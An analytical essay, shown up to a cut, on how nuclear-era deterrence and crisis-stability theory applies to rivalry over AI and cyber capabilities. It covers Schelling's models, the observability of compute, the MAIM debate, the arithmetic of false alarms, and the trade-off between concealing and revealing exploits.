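# Deterrence and crisis stability among many actors with software-based capabilities

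## How deterrence and crisis stability worked between nuclear powers

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect that the harm it would suffer, or the chance of failure, outweighs the gain. The practice is ancient, but most of the theory dates from the early Cold War, when American strategists asked how the United States and the Soviet Union, each able to wreck the other with nuclear weapons, could avoid a war that neither wanted. They came to think that each side needed weapons that could survive a surprise attack and hit back. They also wanted crises to be stable, meaning that neither side would gain by striking first or fear a first strike by the other.

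People now use the same vocabulary to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and cyber operations, where many states and private firms compete through software that outsiders can barely see, its makers change quickly and thieves can copy. How much of the theory applies there depends on the conditions that made it work between Washington and Moscow.

### Threats, denial and the second strike

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied many of the definitions still in use. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes threats that keep an adversary from starting something from threats that make it act or stop. Strategists call the first deterrence and the second compellence. A driver who parks across a road deters, because the other driver must then decide whether to crash. A driver who wants a blocked road cleared has a harder task, because he must arrange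 to collide unless the obstacle moves.

Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, while deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for instance by hardening or hiding the target. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) draws several requirements for both from Schelling's work. The adversary has to understand the threat and believe it, and the threat has to affect something the adversary values. It also has to come with an assurance, a believable promise that an actor who holds back will not be harmed anyway. People tend to forget this assurance, but without it the adversary gains nothing by complying.

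Two nuclear arsenals do not automatically deter each other, because an attacker would aim at the weapons meant for retaliation. Albert Wohlstetter's RAND paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* questioned the 1950s belief that deterrence was more or less automatic, a belief he found in Winston Churchill, Raymond Aron, George Kennan and many others. Schelling compared the problem to a gunfight in the Old West, where the revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so whoever drew first had the advantage. If both men could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have much reason to draw first.

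A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. The strength of its force therefore depends on how much of it would survive. Schelling noted that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. It also follows, though it sounds perverse, that defences should protect weapons before cities. Similarly, a missile submarine that nobody can find is reassuring even when it belongs to the enemy, because an enemy that does not fear losing its deterrent has less reason to use it early. Schelling likened the arrangement to an exchange of hostages, with each population living within the other side's reach.

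### When a threat is enough

A simple calculation shows how the parts of a deterrent threat combine. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of any real case.

Let the status quo be worth 0 to a challenger. If it acts and meets no response, it gains G. If it acts and the defender responds, it loses the prize and pays a punishment cost C. Call the chance of a response r. The challenger can then expect

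(1 − r) × G − r × C

from acting, and it holds back if this is no better than 0, which happens when r is at least G/(G + C). With G = 10 and C = 40 the threshold is 10/50, or 0.20. A one-in-five chance of retaliation is enough, because the punishment is so much larger than the prize.

The chance of a response is itself a product of several things going right. The defender has to detect the act, then work out who did it, then be willing to respond:

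r = detection × attribution × willingness to respond

Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. With 0.9 for detection, 0.95 for attribution and 0.9 for willingness, r is about 0.77, far above the threshold. Attribution alone could fall to about 0.25 before the threat stopped working. But because the probabilities are multiplied, moderate weakness in all three steps does as much harm as severe weakness in one. If each step has a 58 per cent chance of success, r is 0.195 and deterrence fails.

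The other terms matter as much as r. If the prize rises from 10 to 160 and the punishment stays the same, the threshold rises to 0.80, so the same 0.77 no longer deters. A technology that gives a decisive advantage to whoever gets it first would raise the prize in this way. Denial lowers the expected prize. If defences halve the chance that the act succeeds, the expected prize drops to 5 and the threshold to about 0.11. An otherwise sound threat can also fail for lack of assurance. If the challenger expects to lose 30 by holding back, because it thinks an attack is coming regardless, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.80.

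The main weakness of deterrence between nuclear powers was willingness, because it was hard to believe that a government would carry out a threat that ended in its own destruction. Schelling proposed that a government could instead threaten a risk of war that it did not fully control. If someone in a rowing boat says "row, or I'll drown us both", the threat is hard to believe, but it becomes credible if they start rocking the boat. On this account, brinkmanship means taking steps that increase the risk of war when neither side knows exactly which step will start one. The threat works because governments make decisions imperfectly, with incomplete evidence, delegated authority, faulty communications and officials who disagree, and these imperfections can also produce a war nobody chose.

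### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The founding example of the crisis stability problem comes from Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether this spiral of suspicion could carry two rational players into a war.

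In the simplest model, a country that strikes first suffers a loss of *a*, whether or not its rival was about to attack, and a country that waits and is struck suffers a loss of *b*. If the country thinks its rival will strike with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is *p* × *b*, so it does better to strike when *p* is above *a*/*b*. If, for illustration, *b* is 100 and *a* is 60, striking makes sense only when the country puts the chance of attack above 0.60. If *a* is 20, the threshold falls to 0.20, and a one-in-four suspicion is enough to start a war. The threshold falls because striking first now avoids more of the loss from being struck, even though neither government has become more hostile. Where both sides have secure second strikes, *a* is close to *b*, so the threshold is close to 1 and there is almost nothing to gain by striking first.

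Schelling stated the rule more generally, as odds. A player should hold back while P/(1 − P) is smaller than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. In the example with a at 60, the loss from wrongly attacking is 60, and the loss from wrongly waiting is 40, the difference between being struck and striking first. The threshold is therefore odds of 1.5, which is again a probability of 0.60.

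Schelling modelled the spiral in the burglar story by giving each player a known background probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, a misread situation or accident. He valued mutual restraint at 1, simultaneous attack at 0, a successful surprise attack at 0.5 and being its victim at -0.5. If both background probabilities are 0.2, restraint remains the best choice for both players, though its expected value drops from 1 to 0.64. If either probability exceeds 0.5, the other player has to attack in self-defence, and the first, knowing this, attacks too. The chance of war therefore either stays at its background level or jumps to certainty, rather than growing with each round of "he thinks that I think" as the story suggests.

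When two rivals act from nervousness, each one's fear increases the other's. Schelling found that a similar spiral can also arise between calm governments if their warning systems are imperfect. Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly require less evidence before retaliating. This makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival reason to require less evidence too. The process either stabilizes or keeps escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

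False alarms happened during the Cold War. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction: Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe one from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region. An airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm that meant war had begun. An officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

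Even when the process settles, both sides end up with alarms more sensitive than they would choose if they could make a binding agreement. Such an agreement is hard to police because the danger lies in how long an officer will wait to be sure and what risk he will accept, and satellites cannot photograph a decision rule. Schelling therefore suggested measures the other side could observe. Countries could visibly reduce their own capacity for surprise attack, or the richer one could even pay for better alarms for the other. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) presents such cooperation with a potential enemy as a way of improving one's own military position. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a magazine article of December 1960, asked for forces that do not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing".

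### Arms races and the counting of missiles

Arms-race stability, which matters over years rather than the days or weeks of a crisis, means that no side has a strong incentive to build up its arms in response to the other. The standard account of how it breaks down is the political scientist Robert Jervis's security dilemma. What one state does for its own safety can leave others less safe, and if they cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, they assume the worst and respond in kind. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps summarises Jervis and puts uncertainty at the centre of the dilemma. States that fear facing a stronger rival later may find it rational to strike sooner.

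Larger arsenals can sometimes make a nuclear balance more stable. In an example Schelling worked through, a defender needs 100 missiles left after a first strike in order to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. To strike safely, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles against 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. The required ratio rises from about one to one to two to one and then three to one, so hiding a few extra missiles, or falling a few behind, matters less as arsenals grow. A treaty capping both sides at low numbers could therefore leave them more nervous than one with a high cap. Schelling called the model too specialised to make a strong case for arms races, but it does show how much of the reasoning relied on numbers that a government could estimate, such as missile counts, accuracies and survivors.

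### What the Cold War setting supplied

These results depended on features of the US-Soviet rivalry that its theorists could mostly take for granted. One was that there were two main players. With one serious opponent, a government had one arsenal to match, one set of intentions to guess at and, if missiles landed, one obvious suspect. Three roughly equal powers would disrupt even the missile calculations, since each would have to account for the other two combined. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that the players were unitary states with tight control over their weapons. No private company owned part of the deterrent and used it to pursue its own interests.

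The weapons were also physical and countable, so each side could work out whether its second-strike forces would survive, and both could later negotiate limits based on detailed knowledge of each other's forces. Even a secret test left traces. After the Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear device in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft with special paper filters picked up the radioactive debris over the following days and weeks. Rehman also recalls that some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe there had been a test until they saw corroborating intelligence.

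Large attacks were traceable for much the same reason. A missile salvo has an identifiable launch point, and few states could have fired one. Attribution, as defined above, was therefore close to 1 for these attacks, which mattered most, and this is why the Cold War literature is mostly about willingness instead.

Finally, the technology changed slowly enough for people to think about it. Schelling hoped missile submarines might stay comparatively safe "for a decade or so", which he thought was long enough to make stable deterrence technically possible. A government that learned of a gap in its defences had a fair chance of closing it before the gap became decisive.

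The history was less tidy than this picture. Kreps points out that from 1945 to 1962 both superpowers were deeply uncertain about each other and stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The warning-system model also shows that the rules officers would use to interpret an alarm, which were among the things that mattered most, were hidden from the start. The superpowers partly created the favourable conditions themselves, with satellites, treaties and submarines, after some very bad years.

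A software-defined capability departs from nearly all of them. The term covers a military or strategic capability that lies mainly in code, data and model weights (the learned numbers in a trained AI system), so its owner can change, copy or hide it without visible new hardware. Kreps, discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, writes that nuclear systems were "hardware-bound, visible, and countable", whereas code can be "copied, concealed, or selectively disclosed". The progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary programs and private computing clusters. Commercial developers do much of the leading work, on timetables that governments do not set.

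Kreps's contrast has limits, because training and running large AI systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several studies that propose controlling these chips roughly as nuclear treaties control uranium and plutonium. The comparison is imperfect, since chips give off no radiation to detect and stolen model weights may escape hardware controls altogether. Still, a rival's computing power is at least partly countable, even when the software it produces is not.

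### Carry over, adapt or replace

Some writers on AI and security think the nuclear-era concepts of deterrence and crisis stability carry over largely intact. Others think the concepts need adapting, and a few think they need replacing.

James Fearon makes the best case for continuity, in the volume that also contains Kreps's chapter. According to Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A disarming first strike would be enormously complex and impossible to test in real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements, computers cut off from outside networks and alternative means of delivery. Even a state with a huge AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The argument is persuasive about nuclear weapons in a world with AI. It is less useful for understanding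 rivalry over AI itself, and Fearon's chief worry is that AGI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, who fit the two-player model badly. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to acquire a disarming capability may still attack. The probability compared with a/b in the reciprocal-fear model is likewise the perceived one.

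Most of the literature takes a middle position. Rehman expects advanced AI to "accelerate and distort" deterrence without erasing it. Better sensors and data processing may help one side find submarines and mobile missiles, but better decoys and faked signals will help the other side hide them. This competition between finding and hiding is as old as nuclear weapons. He still finds much of value in Cold War thinking about mutual vulnerability and escalation, provided people read it critically. He sees much less precedent for private AI firms becoming entangled with nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to receive warning and to order or withhold nuclear use.

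Hatz's review, the broadest evidence on how researchers use the nuclear comparison, covers 43 works that draw on nuclear history or theory for lessons about governing AI. She sorts them into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. A recurring point across the works is that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is intangible, moves fast, comes largely from private industry, is hard to verify and has not produced a shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful in spite of these differences, and sometimes because of them. It gives researchers a language for describing strategic problems. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under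 international control that Moscow saw as an attempt to lock in US dominance. Finally, it makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals, because serious people once discussed equally ambitious ones.

One of her examples of a nuclear concept reworked for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. Her sample leans towards authors who found something to borrow, since she excluded works that made no recommendations for AI governance or engaged too little with a nuclear case. The review is good evidence of how the analogy can help researchers, but weaker evidence that nuclear-style deterrence would hold between AI powers, which a literature review could hardly settle.

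Trinkunas and Lin come closest to calling for deterrence theory to be replaced. They write that, because of how emerging technologies affect stability, the assumptions of rationality and deterrence "no longer hold". They argue that non-nuclear tools may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, that more states are acquiring these tools, and that shorter decision times push leaders towards mental shortcuts. In cyber strategy, persistence theorists go further and argue that deterrence is the wrong model for networks where rivals are in constant contact.

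But Trinkunas and Lin's remedies are rather traditional. They suggest relying on submarines and aircraft instead of fixed land-based missiles, waiting until an attack has verifiably landed before retaliating, and keeping human operators in the warning chain. These measures restore the survivable forces and the time to decide that earlier theorists wanted. The older theory also relied less on cool calculation than Trinkunas and Lin imply, since much of Schelling's work concerns nervousness, accident and governments only partly in control of themselves.

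Some of the disagreement arises because people are addressing different questions. Fearon and Rehman write mainly about whether nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, whereas MAIM is about deterring the development of that AI. Lonergan distinguishes deterring development from deterring particular military uses of AI, and expects deterring development to be much harder. A government that wants to forbid a future capability has to describe something that does not yet exist and recognise when a rival is getting close to it.

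## What rivals can and cannot see of a software capability

Observability is how well an outsider can tell whether a capability exists, how strong it is and what it is for. Governments could learn much of this about a missile silo from a photograph. A government that fears a rival's AI programme can often establish that the rival owns a lot of computing power, but has to guess much of the rest.

Nuclear monitors faced a milder version of the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that the last stages of assembling a bomb can take place in small laboratories and are hard to observe. Monitors therefore watched the earlier step, the production of enriched uranium or plutonium, which needs large plants or gives off detectable emissions. Even then, they largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. Computing hardware is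 AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, but it is a less reliable measure of capability because the amount of computing needed for a given capability keeps falling.

### From the building to the model

Developers train leading models on large clusters of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how conspicuous data centres of different sizes are. It measures their size in H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a standard unit of AI computing power.

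| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Very few buildings of the same floor area |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container | A large share of commercial buildings |

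The best evidence for how large a data centre must be for rivals to detect it comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this is a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records also help reveal data centres, which draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw steady loads too, and a rival government can order its utilities not to share the records. A state could also power a data centre off the grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

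Outsiders can also track the chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the facilities for only 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding clusters on the seabed and finds that using an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

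In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains why even an exact map of the world's computing hardware would not be enough for strategic stability. One country may operate a data centre on another's territory, so the location does not show who controls it. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for paying customers or do something else. Developers with better algorithms also get more out of each chip.

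A model's weights are files that look like any other data, and a thief or an employee can copy them while leaving the originals in place. Satellites cannot detect the files or the copying, so outsiders would have to rely on spies, whistleblowers, careless talk or hiring patterns. These sources can reveal what a laboratory is trying to do, but a hiring spree is weak evidence that the work succeeded.

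Released models are the most direct evidence of a software capability, because a rival can run its own tests on them. Published evaluations are less direct, since the developer usually chooses what to report. Even good access does not produce an agreed measure of capability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe current assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often inaccurate. They expect governments to draw different conclusions about the balance of power, so two sides could enter a war that each believed it had a good chance of winning.

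### Why the visible signs mislead

Judging a rival's software capability by its hardware can lead observers to underestimate it. The standard example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their leading models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. The release surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, as well as many American developers.

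Efficiency gains also shrink the facility that a monitor has to find. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for some dangerous capability every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 after three years, still enough for a satellite analyst to notice. After four years it would need 6,250, too few for the analyst to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the actual rate, but they say the search for hidden facilities is likely to be the first part of any AI agreement to fail as the computing requirement falls.

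Specialists disagree on how much computing power is dangerous. Of eight proposals for international agreements, four set a strict ceiling on the computation used to train a model. The lowest ceiling is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and the highest is 10²⁷, a thousand times more.

Brundage expects computing power to remain a key difference between competitors, because a developer does better with more chips whatever the quality of its algorithms. A chip count is therefore reasonable evidence of what a country could do over several years, but much weaker evidence of what one laboratory can do this month, which is what a government would want to know in a crisis.

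Released models are also imperfect evidence, because they show only the minimum of what a company can do. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, during which outsiders had no direct way to test its best model. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought companies would sell cheaper versions and hold back the strongest, partly because competitors can train their own models on a released model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

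These are expectations from a small group, and the interviewees also mentioned factors that work against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Brundage noted in 2025 that two years earlier companies had sometimes held finished models for many months, whereas their reports now described external testing that lasted days or weeks. Nobody outside the companies has a good measure of how far internal models are ahead of released ones. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell.

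The gap matters more once companies use AI to develop AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) calls internal use "upstream" of public release, because the systems a company runs in-house affect how quickly it develops the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) separates two cases that outsiders tend to confuse. One is an unreleased model, whose abilities are hard to assess. The other is a model that does privileged work inside the company, such as research, and that may already be on sale to the public. A rival could therefore test a model thoroughly and still not know that it does half the work in its developer's laboratory.

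### Arnold's objection and the reply

MAIM's threat of sabotage can work only if the threatening state knows when a rival is getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither the United States nor China can count on knowing this.

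MAIM's proposers look for signs of a rival's progress mainly in computing power, chips and data centres. Arnold would give comparable weight to new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, which are much harder to observe. He adds that if progress comes in bursts, a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone abroad clearly understands what has happened. The work is also spread across at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone, some of them on several sites.

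His last objection concerns the spying that MAIM depends on. An agent sent to check a rival's progress can also steal the means of catching up, and the rival cannot tell which the agent came to do. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to feed the agent false information that makes its programme look less advanced than it is.

Arnold worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and order an attack. He also worries that it might fail to notice a new architecture and do nothing until too late. Since each government knows that the other faces the same choice, Schelling's burglar problem returns. Arnold would keep MAIM, but he thinks states could improve it by tracking more signs and agreeing on clear thresholds for action.

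Dan Hendrycks, one of MAIM's proposers, replied a month later with a colleague in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that the danger comes from developing superintelligence at all, not from MAIM in particular. They say states would be spying on each other and planning sabotage even if no one had named the practice. They also think observation is easier than Arnold suggests, because leading data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

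Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about where the danger comes from, but that does not make the threat of sabotage workable. A state that threatens to sabotage a project when it reaches a certain stage has to know which stage the project has reached. The activity they most want to deter is fully autonomous AI research, and a data centre running AI researchers looks the same from above as one running customer-service bots. A saboteur can locate the building by its size and heat, but cannot tell from these when to act. For the timing, their argument depends on lax security, which companies have strong reasons to fix. Arnold already sees some signs that they are fixing it.

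### The arithmetic of false alarms

Arnold puts no numbers on his two kinds of error, but some simple ones show how serious the problem is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project is a real breakout, meaning a dash for a decisive capability. Suppose also that a government's intelligence service raises an alarm in 80 per cent of real cases, and wrongly raises one in 10 per cent of the others. All three figures are invented, and the service they describe is a fairly good one. Over 1,000 such cases the results would be:

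| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breakout | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No breakout | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30 per cent. A government that attacked on every alarm would hit an innocent project about seven times out of ten. False alarms outnumber real ones because there are 19 innocent projects for every real breakout. If only 1 per cent of projects were real breakouts, fewer than 8 per cent of alarms would be real.

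Even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 30 to 34 per cent if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. Cutting false alarms from 10 to 2 per cent, while still catching 80 per cent of breakouts, would raise it to 68 per cent. If a second source with the original error rates also raised an alarm, the share would be 77 per cent, but only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. When two agencies react to the same purchase of chips, the second alarm adds no new evidence.

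Whether an alarm with a 30 per cent chance of being correct justifies an attack depends on the stakes. The odds that it is correct are 40 to 95, or 0.42, so under Schelling's rule for wrong attacks and wrong delays, attacking makes sense if wrongly waiting would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as wrongly attacking. A government that regards a rival's superintelligence as the end of its independence will think the ratio is far higher than that. It could accept every number in the table and still attack, knowing that the alarm was probably false. Doubt about the evidence restrains a government only if it thinks it could survive wrongly waiting.

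False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they reduce what a rival gains by holding back. If every alarm leads to sabotage, a rival that races faces an 80 per cent chance of attack and one that holds back still faces 10 per cent, so restraint lowers the risk by 70 percentage points. With a worse service, one that detected 60 per cent of breakouts and raised false alarms in 40 per cent of other cases, restraint would lower the risk by only 20 points, and most of the assurance that deterrence depends on would be gone. The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of laboratories being watched. At the 10 per cent rate, a government watching twelve laboratories, none of them close to a breakout, has a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

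A first alarm is a good reason to look harder, ask the rival for an explanation and take reversible steps, but a poor reason to destroy something. The figures in the table also depend on the rival not adapting to the alarm. A real rival would study which signs set it off and suppress them, or produce them on purpose elsewhere, so an error rate measured in quiet times may not hold in a crisis.

### Concealing or revealing

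A state that wants to deter a rival has to let the rival see something. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not yet told anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a difficulty with revealing capabilities. The film's machine would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, but many modern capabilities would be less effective, because an adversary who learns how they work can fix the weakness they rely on.

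Software exploits are the clearest case of a capability that a state can lose by revealing it, unlike a tank shown in a parade. An exploit uses a particular flaw in a program, which the program's owner can patch. A rival may not believe a state that only claims it can switch off the rival's missiles, but if the state proves the claim, the rival learns where to look for the flaw.

In their 2020 article *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long ask when states reveal such capabilities anyway during a long peacetime rivalry. They find two conditions that make it more likely: the state could replace the capability, and it doubts that the adversary can produce a countermeasure. A rough formula shows how the two fit together. Revealing pays if

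d × D > s × W

where D is the value of deterring the rival, d is how much the disclosure raises the chance of doing so, s is the chance that the rival then fixes the weakness, and W is the wartime value the state would lose. If D is 100, d is 0.3, s is 0.9 and W is 50, revealing gains 30 and costs 45, so the state should keep quiet. If it has a second exploit that does most of the same job, W might be only 10, and the cost drops to 9. If the rival is slow and s is 0.2, the cost is 10 even without a spare.

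During the Cold War, the United States concealed some capabilities and revealed others. According to East German intelligence sources, it developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command. Washington kept the programme secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. Disclosure was less risky in this case because the ability to intercept the traffic was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was unlikely to overhaul its communications quickly. But when a spy ring told Moscow how well the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines, the United States needed years to recover part of that ability.

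In *Article Review 145*, a review of the 2020 article, Holmes (2020) recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. The United States seems to have managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth worked and fed them false technical details, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Holmes adds that secrecy also has a military drawback, because a weapon that forces never practise with in realistic conditions may perform badly or not at all.

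This approach is harder with an exploit, since the defender can use even a hint about which system is vulnerable to decide where to start searching. Commentators writing for Harvard's Belfer Center propose that a state deliberately reveal one perishable cyber technique and accept losing it. The rival patches that flaw but still doesn't know what others the state can exploit. The idea makes sense for a state with a large stock of exploits, which is Green and Long's first condition, but much less for a state with one or two.

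Secrecy is especially dangerous when cyber operations target nuclear command systems. Gartzke and Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016) that hacking these systems can undermine deterrence and make war more likely in a crisis. A nuclear threat deters only if the opponent knows about it, but a cyber operation depends on secrecy. An attacker with hidden access may press harder in a confrontation, while the victim still believes its deterrent works and sees no reason to back down. The attacker cannot correct that belief without revealing the intrusion and losing its access.

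Secrecy can also mislead a state's own side. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes and have to take them on trust. One participant called these programmes "magic pixie dust". Very few officials know about all of these programmes, and those who do have little time. With AI, the knowledge may be held entirely outside government, by a company that has not released its best model, and the company's government would then have trouble deciding what to reveal.

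If an advanced AI model can find new software flaws quickly, its owner can reveal one and expect to find more, so disclosure gives up less than it would for the owner of a single exploit. But rivals may copy the model, or be alarmed by the demonstration and speed up their own work. Where states threaten to sabotage whoever gets ahead, an impressive result may also attract the attack it was meant to prevent. A leading state then has reason to look weaker than it is, and a trailing state has reason to look stronger, which raises observers' error rates.

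### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot judge each other's capabilities or limits. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. Once AGI arrived, it could help stabilise crises, because governments could use it to forecast how others would react to a blockade or a sanction. Brundage thinks the fast pace is itself the problem. Companies and states in a hurry neglect safety and security, and the strategic situation can change within weeks or months, before anyone has built the habits and agreements that made nuclear rivalry tolerable.

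The invented error rates can help test the two claims. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance each year of a false alarm serious enough to act on. Its chance of at least one is 79 per cent over 15 years of uncertainty but 27 per cent over three, which supports Kreps's claim that a shorter period of uncertainty leaves fewer chances for a mistake. But suppose the slower race gives the government time to check each alarm against a second, independent source, and it acts only when both agree. The yearly chance of a mistake drops to 1 per cent, and the chance over 15 years is only 14 per cent. The slower race is then safer, which supports Brundage, although the double check would catch only 64 per cent of real breakouts. Which claim is right therefore depends on whether the government uses the extra years to improve its checking.

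Kreps's argument therefore depends more on openness than on speed, and she assumes that governments and competing companies can observe test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs. She also admits that a state may lose out if it opens up and its rival does not. Several of the signs she would rely on, such as computing power and energy use, measure scale much better than capability. If companies keep their research-capable models internal, as half of those 20 interviewees expected, rivals would be able to see the least during the most important stage of a faster race.

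The two also disagree about dates. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and proposes acceleration to shorten the long period of ambiguity before it arrives. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. If the shorter estimates are right, there will be no long period of ambiguity, and further acceleration would mostly reduce the time for checking.

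Her historical example, the superpower crises of 1945 to 1962, also fits Brundage's case better than her own. Washington and Moscow got out of that period by spending years learning to watch and talk to each other, rather than by building weapons faster. Allison and Herzog find that nuclear monitoring has usually improved in jumps after a crisis or an unpleasant discovery, while the technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme now improve steadily because commercial customers pay for them. If AI monitoring also improves only after a scare, a fast race would leave monitors very few chances to learn.

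## Attributing attacks and the experience of cyber conflict

Rivalry over advanced AI has produced few crises to learn from, but states have been breaking into one another's computers for about three decades, which makes cyber conflict the longest record of strategic competition through software. It has tested deterrence under two conditions that Cold War theorists seldom had to consider. Victims often cannot tell who attacked them, and most attacks do too little damage to justify a war.

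### Which machine, which organisation, whose orders

To attribute a cyberattack, a victim must work out which machine the attack came from, which organisation was using the machine, and whether that organisation's leaders intended the attack. Answering one of these questions may not help much with the next.

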